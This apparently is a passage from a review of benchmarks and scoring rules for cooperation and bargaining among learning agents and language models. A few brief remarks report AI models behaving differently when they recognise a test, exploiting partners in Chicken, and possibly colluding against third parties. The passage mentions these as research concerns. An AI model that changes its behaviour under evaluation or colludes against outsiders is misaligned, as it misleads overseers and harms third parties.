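Here ∇V₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ would raise player 2's reward fastest, and η is the step size. If an agent answers defection with defection, cooperation becomes more rewarding for its opponent, so the opponent's next update will tend towards cooperation. LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat this way, without anyone programming it. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on matching pennies, a zero-sum game, and on a social dilemma played on a grid.

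The other algorithm has reciprocity built in. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, wanted a version of tit-for-tat for games where no single move counts as "defect". Their approximate Markov tit-for-tat works as follows:

1. In training, it learns a cooperative policy by maximising the players' total payoff, and a selfish policy by maximising each player's own payoff.
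2. In the game, it starts with the cooperative policy.
3. After each move, it estimates how much the other player gained by not making the cooperative move, and adds this to a running total.
4. If the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the other player more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich chose total payoff as the goal because their games were symmetric. They wrote that how to split the gains was an important question but beyond the scope of their paper. They also noted that a designer could replace total payoff with another objective without changing the rest of the algorithm. Stastny and colleagues did this, training some agents to maximise total payoff and others to maximise an "inequity-averse" function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

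### Cooperation within runs and failure between them

They trained each kind of agent 40 times on repeated Bach or Stravinsky and compared policies from the same run with policies from separate runs.

| Agents | Runs | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Same | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA | Separate | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising total payoff | Same | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising total payoff | Separate | 3.87 | 0.97 |
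| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | Same | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | Separate | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | Separate | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With LOLA, both players' average payoffs fell by about half. Nearly every LOLA run had settled on always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky or alternating between them, and policies from different runs were often incompatible. If they had also learned to punish departures from those patterns, as tit-for-tat does, payoffs would have fallen further. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every LOLA run had learned to cooperate, and policies from separate runs cooperated with each other too.

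The LOLA result is weak evidence about fairness, though. LOLA had no welfare function, and its runs reached different outcomes largely by chance. These differences resemble the private conventions in Hanabi more than a dispute about who deserves what. According to the later paper, unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric version of the game, where there is little to dispute.

The tit-for-tat agents provide a cleaner test. Agents with the same welfare function cooperated almost perfectly across runs, while those with different ones earned nothing. This was predictable from the design, because one agent always chooses Bach, the other always chooses Stravinsky, and neither can give in, even though either would earn more by doing so. The experiment still shows a gap in the algorithm that the Prisoner's Dilemma could not have revealed.

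Different algorithms can also do badly together in games with a single cooperative outcome. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports results for two descendants of LOLA, Shaper and M-FOS, in a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two Shaper agents averaged about 16.5 points and two M-FOS agents about 16.3. When a Shaper agent met an M-FOS agent, they averaged only 7.3 and 5.1. Cross-play would therefore be useful even for researchers who keep the old games.

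### A score that doesn't take sides

If a benchmark for bargaining problems used total payoff, the obvious metric, two agents that always choose Stravinsky would score 4 out of a possible 5, even though they cooperated perfectly by an egalitarian standard. Designers who selected algorithms by that score would tend to discard the ones that share equally, and those who used the worst-off player's payoff instead would tend to discard the ones that create the most value.

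The outcome that total payoff favours also depends on how each player's rewards are measured. Dividing all of player 1's payoffs by four doesn't change what player 1 would choose in any situation, but Bach now gives (1, 1) and Stravinsky gives (0.5, 2). Total payoff switches from favouring Bach to favouring Stravinsky, while the worst-off player's payoff switches from favouring Stravinsky to favouring Bach. The product of the payoffs still favours an even mixture.

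Every welfare function that Stastny and colleagues consider has a drawback, including the product. Another of these functions, the Kalai–Smorodinsky function, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get. In Bach or Stravinsky, this also means alternating, which gives each player 75 per cent of their maximum.

| Welfare function | Same answer if one player's payoffs are rescaled | Same choice between two outcomes if a third is added | No one loses when available payoffs rise |
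|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | No | Yes | No |
| Worst-off player's payoff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product of gains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |

In the later paper, Stastny and colleagues avoid choosing one function by giving agents credit for doing well on any function in a set W. For a pair of policies π, they define

NormalizedScore(π) = max over w in W of [ w(π) − w(π_d) ] / [ max over π′ of w(π′) − w(π_d) ]

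Here π_d is the policies that players follow when cooperation fails. For each welfare function, the fraction measures how far the pair got from failure towards the best possible result. The score is the highest of these fractions.

Suppose W contains total payoff and the worst-off player's payoff. Always choosing Bach scores 5/5 on the first and 1/2 on the second, so its overall score is 1. Always choosing Stravinsky scores 4/5 and 2/2, so its overall score is also 1. Mismatching every time scores 0. The score also allows comparisons between games with different payoffs, and these confirmed the earlier pattern. Separately trained agents typically cooperated in games with one cooperative outcome. In asymmetric bargaining problems, their scores dropped a little when they had the same welfare function and a lot when they had different ones.

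The score still depends on the choice of W. Alternating scores only 0.9 in this example because it is second best on both functions. Adding the product to W would raise its score to 1. The normalised score also doesn't show which player gave in. An agent that accepts every demand can help its pair get a perfect score while earning very little for the company that deployed it, so a developer choosing an algorithm would also want to know each player's payoff.

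### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

Stastny and colleagues then designed an algorithm to do better on this kind of test. They call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms in different circumstances, where a norm specifies acceptable behaviour and a punishment for violating it. Their version of tit-for-tat has a set of welfare functions instead of one. It starts with one of them and picks again if the other player seems to be following a different function from the set. In the simplest version, it picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as real defection.

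They tested it in Bach or Stravinsky and in a new Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can pick up a "Cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player whose colour matches can pick up a "Disagreement" coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin maximises total payoff, but it is fairer to let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a Disagreement coin. The table gives normalised scores for separately trained agents.

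| Player 1's welfare functions | Player 2: total payoff | Player 2: inequity-averse | Player 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When player 1 maximised total payoff and player 2 was inequity-averse, the score was 0.12. Making player 2 flexible raised it to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raised it to 0.91. But when player 1 was inequity-averse and player 2 maximised total payoff, the score was 0.92 without flexibility. A likely explanation is that in the first case each player's idea of fairness favoured itself, so player 1 punished player 2 for taking coins that player 2 considered its due. In the reverse case, each was content with less than the other would have allowed. Normative disagreement may therefore be most harmful when it coincides with self-interest, and companies have a reason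 to prefer whichever welfare function benefits them.

Flexibility has a drawback, which the working paper illustrates with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Each player announces which welfare functions it will accept. If the lists overlap, the players use a function drawn at random from the overlap; otherwise, each uses its own favourite.

| | Player 2 accepts either | Player 2 insists on inequity-averse |
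|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on total payoff** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players are flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on total payoff, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on the inequity-averse function. If both insist, they get nothing. The protocol has therefore turned the original dispute into a game of Chicken. In a purely cooperative game, announcing that you'll accept either option never lowers your payoff.

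Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose player 2's policy is part of the equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). By the definition of an equilibrium, player 1 can't earn more than 2 against that policy. If player 1's policy is part of the equilibrium with payoffs (4, 1), player 2 can't earn more than 1 against it. These two policies can therefore earn at most 2 and 1 when they play each other. A policy that reliably lets a stubborn partner earn more than this is open to exploitation. The tit-for-tat agents earned 0 each and the LOLA agents earned 1.30 and 0.70, all below this limit, so designers can still make agents cooperate better.

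### Could developers simply agree in advance?

Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function before they train anything. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché propose such a scheme for agents that keep learning after deployment. Each agent learns to maximise the agreed function and applies a statistical test to the other agent's moves to check that it is doing the same. If the test suggests that it isn't, the first agent punishes it for an episode. These agents learned to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. But those games have one obvious cooperative outcome, so the experiments didn't test the difficult part, getting developers to agree on a function.

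How hard it is for developers to agree depends on the roles they expect their agents to play. Suppose two companies' agents will each be player 1 half the time. Always choosing Bach then earns each company (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 per round, alternating earns 2.25 and always choosing Stravinsky earns 2. Both companies should therefore prefer to maximize total payoff, which removes the disagreement. The disagreement remains if one company's agents are always buyers and the other's are always sellers. According to the working paper, agreement might be easy in games as simple as Bach or Stravinsky, but developers of more complex systems probably won't be able to coordinate on every detail.

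The agents in these experiments also knew each other's payoffs, whereas real negotiators often have a reason to misrepresent theirs. Suppose the players agree to choose whichever concert is better for the worst-off player. If player 1 falsely claims that Stravinsky is worth only 0.5 instead of 2, the rule will select Bach, and player 1 will earn 4. Hidden payoffs would probably make bargaining harder, so these simple experiments may understate the problem.

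In another respect it may overstate the problem. The policies stopped learning before they played together, so an agent earning no reward could not learn that giving in would earn it some. An agent that kept learning probably would, although a stubborn partner could then take advantage of it.

Communication can help, but it isn't a complete solution. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios, each based on one of six simple games. In scenarios based on Battle of the Sexes, another name for Bach or Stravinsky, two copies of the same model chose the same option 47 per cent of the time without communicating, slightly less than the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins.

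Cobben and colleagues then tried several remedies on six of the models. A trusted mediator, which privately recommends an action to each player, worked best. Across all the games, it raised the share of choices that maximised total payoff by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, exchanging messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 per cent, and contracts raised it to 38 per cent. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve, the kind of exploitation Stastny and colleagues warned about. All six games were symmetric, so a mediator could recommend a solution fair to both sides. In an asymmetric game, someone would first have to choose the mediator's welfare function.

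Language models may also share ideas about fairness that networks trained from scratch lack. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bargaining game in which players claim items without communicating and lose points when they claim the same ones. The larger of two open models, GPT-oss-120B, achieved high payoffs for both players. Giving the models more time to reason didn't improve the results.

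### Have later benchmarks adopted such games?

Some researchers were already using games with conflicting preferences. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) studied groups whose members liked different colours of berry and had to agree on which to plant. Leibo and colleagues included a version of Bach or Stravinsky in their 2021 set of games. But the main score in that series is average reward per player, which ranks outcomes in the same order as total payoff. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the expanded version, acknowledges that players who learned to take turns harvesting apples would get no credit for the fairer split.

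Researchers have mostly tested methods descended from LOLA on familiar games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. Chicken is a bargaining problem, but it is symmetric. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes Battle of the Sexes with mirrored payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), so choosing between the two outcomes with a fair coin would again satisfy every impartial welfare function.

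Cobben and colleagues left out asymmetric games because differences in power or information would make it harder to tell why a model failed to cooperate. They compared three welfare functions but reported only total payoff, because the same outcomes were best under all three in 90 per cent of their scenarios. That is reasonable for their benchmark, but the overlap is so high partly because of the games they chose. A model could do well on all 1,535 scenarios without ever having to choose between outcomes like (4, 1) and (2, 2).

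The Concordia Contest, a 2024 competition for language-model agents, came closer to what Clifton wanted. Clifton co-wrote the paper about it, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). The contest's scenarios included haggling over prices and friends choosing a pub. Contestants' agents faced unfamiliar partners in scenarios that the organisers had held back. The organisers decided in advance which behaviour counted as cooperative in each scenario, and scored agents on how many players cooperated. They therefore did not have to compare one player's welfare with another's, but it also meant that they, not the players, defined cooperation.

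Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, built much larger bargaining games. In most of them, ten players negotiate over 15 goals, which some players may want and others oppose. Players take turns offering each other deals, and once they commit to an action they can't withdraw. They receive their payoffs only at the end, so they have to judge each deal by guessing how the rest of the negotiation will go. Benac and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

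- The short-sighted method values a deal by its immediate payoff.
- The cautious method assumes that good outcomes will happen anyway, so it mainly avoids deals that could do harm.
- The threat-aware method assumes that others will carry out credible threats, so it tries to secure gains early.

The table gives the total gain over not negotiating in games where the players' interests were often opposed.

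| Type of game | Short-sighted | Cautious | Threat-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced gains and losses | **14.5** | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Mostly losses | 5.7 | **12.4** | −185.8 |
| Mostly losses, with deceptive offers | −12.8 | **11.6** | −196.6 |
| Mostly gains | 46.9 | −260.5 | **53.7** |

No method was best in every row. Some of the averages are very uncertain, including the −260.5, and the cautious method's lead in the second row could be due to chance. But the threat-aware method was clearly best in the last row and by far the worst in the row above. A researcher who tested only on games with mostly gains would keep it, while one who tested on games with deceptive offers would drop it. Benac and colleagues also tried two reinforcement learning methods on balanced games, and both did worse on average than not negotiating.

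They also created five games from position papers people had written for a climate negotiation exercise. The threat-aware method had the highest average in these games, 26.6 against 18.9 for the short-sighted one, but the difference is within the margin of error.

The players in this benchmark have conflicting interests, as Stastny and colleagues asked for, but they know what everyone else wants, and the benchmark still scores methods by total payoff. Benac and colleagues designed their framework so that other researchers can add hidden preferences, or players who try to maximise the worst-off player's payoff.

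## Widening the range of test games and opponents

The choice of test games can decide which negotiating method looks best, so it helps to test on a wider variety of games and opponents. A benchmark's designer has to decide what kind of variety to aim for, because even hundreds of test cases can differ only in ways that hardly matter.

### Three ways for test cases to differ

| What varies | Two test cases differ if | Example |
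|---|---|---|
| Payoff structure | Reordering the actions, swapping the players or changing the units of a player's payoffs can't turn one game into the other | The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken |
| Other players | They call for different best replies | A partner who always cooperates and one who plays tit-for-tat |
| Surface detail | Only the story, pictures or labels change | Two prisoners and two rival shops with the same payoffs |

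A benchmark can be wide in one of these senses and narrow in another. Cobben and colleagues' scenarios have many different stories but only six underlying games. These senses are harder to separate in large games. In SMACv2, for example, random teams and starting positions change which moves work, but the players still share one goal and face the same kind of enemy.

Varying the story around a game is still useful, because a language model might cooperate when the game is about prisoners and defect when the same game is about shops. A test with only one of these stories would miss the difference. But new stories cannot show how an algorithm handles a conflict of interest that none of the games contain.

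### Random games and named games

Zawadzki and colleagues complained that most claims about the performance of multi-agent learning algorithms rested on small experiments. *Run the GAMUT*, by Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues, explains why filling payoff matrices with random numbers, the easiest way to get more games, isn't enough. They went through several hundred books and papers and identified 122 sets of games that economists, computer scientists and others had found interesting. Random payoffs have zero probability of producing a game from any of these sets. In a zero-sum game, for example, the two payoffs in every cell must add up to zero, and independent random numbers almost never do.

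They therefore wrote GAMUT, a program with 35 generators that together cover 71 of the 122 sets. To make a Prisoner's Dilemma, GAMUT draws four numbers that satisfy

T > R > P > S and R > (S + T)/2

Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other player gets S. The second condition makes mutual cooperation better than taking turns to exploit each other.

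Nudelman and colleagues ran Q-learning, minimax-Q and WoLF on 100 games of each of 13 types. No algorithm was best overall. Minimax-Q usually did worse than WoLF but dominated it in the Traveler's Dilemma. The researchers used the same settings for every game and didn't claim to show which algorithm was best, only that the comparison depended heavily on the type of game.

GAMUT draws its range of games from published work, so it may lack the kinds of games missing from that work. Researchers testing methods for finding approximate Nash equilibria later found GAMUT insufficient because many of its games have good approximate equilibria that are easy to find.

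### All 78 two-by-two games

A researcher can test every possible game when the games are very small. Suppose two players have two actions each, and each player ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) without ties. Each player has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 payoff matrices. Many of these are the same game with the rows, columns or players swapped. Symmetric games account for 48 of the matrices, which form 12 groups of four equivalent matrices. The other 528 form 66 groups of eight, so there are 78 different games.

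The Prisoner's Dilemma accounts for four of the 576 matrices, so about one random matrix in 144 will match its order of preferences. But a random matrix has no chance of matching the exact symmetry that GAMUT's definition requires. How varied a set of random games looks therefore depends on which definition a researcher uses.

*Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2012) tested five algorithms on all 78 games and on 500 random three-player games. JAL and CJAL use the other players' past actions to predict what they will do, and CJAL also allows for the possibility that their actions depend on its own. The other three are Nash-Q, a version of WoLF, and RegMat, which learns from regret. The table gives averages over all the games.

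| Algorithm | Matches ending at a Nash equilibrium | Matches ending at a Pareto-optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RegMat | 91.1% | 80.7% |
| WoLF | 91.0% | 80.1% |
| JAL | 90% | 82.7% |
| Nash-Q | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| CJAL | 86.9% | 84.6% |

The two columns rank the algorithms in almost opposite orders. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, counts towards the second column but not the first. But the differences are only a few percentage points. In the 57 two-player games where the players had different favourite outcomes, the algorithms' average payoffs were statistically indistinguishable. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy conclude that the choice of algorithm depends on which kind of outcome the designer wants.

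The 78 games are a complete set only if rankings are all that matter. They leave out ties and payoff sizes, and in an asymmetric bargaining game those sizes can determine which outcome a welfare function favours.

### When the type of game changes the winner

In *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, Bouzy and Métivier (2010) compared 12 players on random games with three actions each and payoffs between −9 and 9. They repeatedly removed the worst player and the payoffs others had earned against it, so that weak opponents wouldn't decide the ranking. The table gives the ranks of five of the players.

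| Algorithm | Unrestricted random games | Cooperative games | Zero-sum games |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Qubed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| UCB | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Exp3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-learning | 9 | 10 | 8 |

UCB ranked well ahead of Exp3 on unrestricted games, but the order reversed on cooperative or zero-sum games. This supports the claim that algorithms rank differently under different evaluations.

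Ranks can exaggerate small differences. In the final of the cooperative tournament, Exp3 averaged 7.34 points per round and M-Qubed averaged 7.32, and it took 5,848 games to separate them. They were about as close in zero-sum games. Someone who used M-Qubed for all three types of game would have lost very little. However, in games with five or more actions, M-Qubed needed more rounds to learn and ranked lower.

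Match length also affected the rankings. Fictitious play, which plays the best reply to the opponent's past mix of actions, was among the top three in matches of 100 rounds, but M-Qubed, S and UCB had overtaken it by a million rounds.

Q-learning's poor results are surprising because it had the highest average in Zawadzki and colleagues' tests. Bouzy and Métivier attribute the difference to having used different opponents. They then changed Q-learning to give less weight to old results and take account of the previous round's actions. This version came first, ahead of M-Qubed, so dropping Q-learning after the first ranking would have meant missing the top-ranked algorithm.

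### Unfamiliar company in Melting Pot

Melting Pot varies the other players as well as the payoffs. Leibo and colleagues built its tests in four steps:

1. They let an algorithm train a group of policies on a game, with unlimited practice.
2. They separately trained a background population of bots for the same game, using special rewards to produce particular habits. In Clean Up, the game about a shared river, one bot cleans only when others are cleaning.
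3. They mixed policies from the two groups in scenarios that they had held out of training.
4. They scored the algorithm by the average reward of its own policies, leaving out the bots.

The tested policies make up most of the group in some scenarios and only a few of its members in others, with strangers filling the remaining places. Another type of scenario fills every place with copies of a single policy, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way. The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios.

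The scenarios revealed problems that didn't show up in training scores. Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and "prosocial" versions of three algorithms, with the prosocial versions sharing rewards among the players. In a multi-player version of Bach or Stravinsky, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. They had practised only with cooperative partners, so strangers who defected could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial versions learned to do significantly better than random.

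Scenarios in which every player was a copy of the same policy exposed a different weakness. In a game about running chemical reactions, an algorithm called OPRE did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in these, because some of its policies had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the suite to more than 250 scenarios on over 50 games. It still lets agents train in the physical environments where they will be tested, in order to isolate how well they deal with unfamiliar players. A program written specifically for those environments can therefore score well.

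### How teams won the 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on four of the Melting Pot games. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

The winning entry used hand-written rules and no learning. Its designers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, watched how the rules performed, and fixed the weaknesses they found. The rules also let the agents distinguish teammates from strangers. The organisers had assumed that learning algorithms wouldn't exploit this difference, but hadn't allowed for hand-written programs. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory between them.

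Testing agents with unfamiliar partners made it harder to win with policies that worked only with each other. But the score included only the tested agents' rewards, so nothing discouraged them from leaving the unfamiliar partners badly off, and high-scoring teams often did.

The held-out scenarios may also have been too familiar to entrants. The organisers designed them to resemble the public ones in relevant ways, but later suspected that they were more similar than intended. Entrants also received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios for ten days and could use them to adjust their programs. Trivedi and colleagues recommend that future contests use more varied scenarios and several measures of group welfare.

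### New opponents every month

A recurring contest can keep adding opponents that earlier entrants never prepared for. *MARL-BattleGrounds*, published in October 2026, announces a monthly tournament starting in January 2027. Researchers will submit a training program, which the organisers will run once on a single graphics card for at most eight hours. The resulting team will play the nine strongest entrants so far and replace the lowest-rated of them if it earns a higher rating. The organisers will release every entrant so that later researchers can train against it.

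Each team has five fighters with different abilities. The benchmark has 52 hand-designed maps, with five held out for choosing between versions of a policy and another five for the final test. The paper compares the benchmark with 16 others and finds that none holds out maps.

In a trial tournament between six learning algorithms and three scripted programs, the results depended heavily on the amount of training. After 40 million steps, every learning algorithm was losing to the scripted programs, so a researcher who stopped there would have preferred the scripts. After about 250 million, the best learning algorithm, a version of IPPO, won 579 of 600 games against the same programs.

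The winner was much less impressive with unfamiliar teammates and opponents. When the researchers replaced one of its five fighters with one trained by a different algorithm, the team scored between 0.8 and 7.2 fewer points per game in 24 of the 25 combinations they tried. A human expert who had designed the game also beat the winner all three times they played.

The benchmark has many maps and opponents, but every game is between two teams, and one can win only if the other loses. An algorithm could lead the tournament for years without having to share a resource or make a deal.

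Generating games automatically could add other kinds of conflict with less effort. DiscoRL's learning rule improved as its training environments became more varied, but a generator may produce games that are too similar, as Gaspard's generator did.

### Language models and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Language-model agents can read the rules of a new game and play it without further training, so varied tests should be easier to arrange, but existing tests still focus on a few problems. One survey screened 500 search results, added a few papers from other sources, and found 32 that evaluate several language-model agents together. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, in which agents want the same result but fail to achieve it, and about half covered conflict.

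Only five papers in the survey covered collusion, meaning cooperation where it is undesirable, and all five used party games such as Werewolf. Players are supposed to deceive each other in those games, so the results are weak evidence of whether agents would collude elsewhere. The survey may have missed some papers, since one person did all the searching and sorting.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that further experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma are unlikely to help. Such games are too simple for predicting behaviour in real settings, but in complicated games it is hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. Models' choices also depend heavily on how a game is worded, and the models have probably read about the classic games during training. A model that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate by accident,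 which would be falsely reassuring. A model may also recognise the test and change its behaviour.

The foundation proposes testing separate properties instead, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment even to its own disadvantage, or how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks and study how it affects group outcomes. The foundation accepts that this approach could fail if the list omits an important property. It would therefore still use simulated dilemmas, but to check predictions rather than to grade agents.

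### Changing the rules around a dilemma

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the Prisoner's Dilemma, added three other dilemmas and varied the rules around all four. One addition was the trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Six language models from 2024 and 2025 played in every possible combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

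| Added rule | Average score, equal mix of models | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Players meet the same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Partners change, but players see each partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| Players also see the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

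For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of selection in which the models that earned more became more common. Selection removed the little cooperation there was when the game had no added rule, but made cooperation almost universal when the game had repeated meetings, mediators or contracts.

The researchers proved that all these kinds of rule can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so theory alone wouldn't have predicted such large differences. The models' ranking also changed between tests. Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning turned off, had the highest average with repeated meetings and with contracts, but the lowest in both tests with changing partners, where Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model, had the highest. The margins of error are large, so chance may explain part of this reversal.

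*CoopEval* partly supports the foundation's case. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this could be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. A benchmark that used only that game might therefore make models look better at cooperating than they are. But accidental cooperation seems a smaller worry with these models than the foundation suggests, because without an added rule, all but the oldest defected almost every time.

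The order of the rules in the table is provisional. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the experiment tried only one or two versions of each rule and that other versions might do better. The group is now studying whether rules that help agents cooperate also help them collude against third parties.

### What variety costs

Suppose a researcher can afford 60 training runs and wants to estimate an algorithm's average score over a large class of games. With G games drawn at random from that class and R runs on each, the variance of the estimate is

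Var(games)/G + Var(runs)/(G × R)

If the variance between games and the variance between runs are both 1, the average score over ten runs on each of six games has a variance of 1/6 + 1/60, or about 0.18. With one run on each of 60 games, the variance is 1/60 + 1/60, or about 0.03. This is a good argument for Melting Pot's original choice of many games with one run each. However, the result of a single run depends partly on luck, and adding a game can take much more work than adding a run because someone has to design and check the game.

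Varying the players increases the amount of testing even faster. With six models, Tewolde and colleagues needed 6² = 36 combinations for each two-player game and 6³ = 216 for the three-player one. An eight-player game, like some in Melting Pot, would need about 1.7 million. Leibo and colleagues avoided testing every combination by drawing groups of players at random.

A benchmark also can't influence research if nobody uses it. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues identified only two multi-agent benchmarks among the hundreds tracked on several popular language-model leaderboards. Very hard tests can also give researchers too little guidance. *MARL-BattleGrounds* includes eight nearly lost positions that a team can still win with perfect play. The nine entrants won 23 of 18,432 attempts, no better than choosing moves at random. Researchers can see from such results that the algorithms lack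 something, but can't use them to decide which of two algorithms to keep.

The variance formula also assumes that the test games come from the class the researcher cares about. If they don't, adding more of them only gives a more precise estimate of performance on a different class of games. For example, dozens more party games would reveal little about whether trading agents will fix prices.

Even when a test set includes a game that exposes an algorithm's weakness, averaging across games can hide the result. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's 57 games with different favourite outcomes, the five algorithms' average payoffs ranged from 3.01 to 3.04. An algorithm whose payoff fell from 3 to the minimum of 1 in one of those games would lose 2/57, or about 0.035, from its average. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst of the five algorithms, and that gap was too small to be statistically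 significant.

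## Turning many scores into one ranking

More games, partners and metrics give researchers more scores, but they still need an aggregation rule to combine those scores and decide which algorithm is best. The rule favours some designs over others, so a wide benchmark can steer research just as a narrow one does.

A designer with one week to improve an algorithm might work on a different weakness depending on how its scores are combined. In a plain average, a gain of 0.3 on one task counts as much as a gain of 0.01 on each of 30 tasks. Raising a score that was already above the middle doesn't change the median. A win rate is the share of comparisons with rivals that an algorithm wins, so it rises only if the algorithm overtakes a rival.

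### The same task twice

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and its designer then adds a copy of the first.

| Algorithm | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Average with task 1 counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | **0.73** |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.70** | 0.67 |

The copy of task 1 adds no information about either algorithm, but it puts A ahead by raising that task's share of the average from a half to two-thirds. A leads whenever that share is above 4/7.

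Benchmark designers can easily add near-copies of a task by accident, and this can change how algorithms rank. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes the averages to about 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order.

Copies of opponents cause the same trouble. Researchers often rate game-playing agents with Elo, a system designed for chess, which gives each player i a rating rᵢ and predicts

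Probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. All three get the same rating, which Balduzzi and colleagues set to 0. Adding a copy of C lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to 63, because A now has two opponents it usually loses to, and B has two it usually beats. These ratings imply that B would beat A about two times in three, but A still wins 90 per cent of their games.

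### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a rule that ignores copies. For algorithms and tasks, it works as follows:

1. Put every algorithm's score on every task in a table, using a common scale such as 0 to 1.
2. Imagine a zero-sum game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks a task. The player wins the score in that cell, and the opponent loses it.
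3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game, allowing both sides to choose at random. If there are several, use the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
4. Rate each algorithm by its average score, weighting each task by the probability that the opponent picks it.

In the two-task example, the opponent picks task 1 with probability 4/7 and task 2 with probability 3/7. A's rating is 0.9 × 4/7 + 0.4 × 3/7 and B's is 0.6 × 4/7 + 0.8 × 3/7, both about 0.69. Any other weights would let one of the algorithms score more than this, so the opponent has no reason to change them. If the designer adds a copy of task 1, the opponent splits the 4/7 equally between the two versions and both ratings stay the same.

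A similar game between agents prevents copied opponents from changing the scores. If A, B and C beat each other in a cycle, each gets a weight of one third. When a second C joins, the two copies get one sixth each, and all four agents remain tied. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this invariance holds in general, so evaluators could include every available task and agent without first removing duplicates.

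However, Nash averaging doesn't show whether A or B is better. Ties for first place are common because every algorithm that the player uses in equilibrium must earn the same amount. When Balduzzi and colleagues rated 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs. They suggest that programs had seemed better than people because the set included too many games that suited programs.

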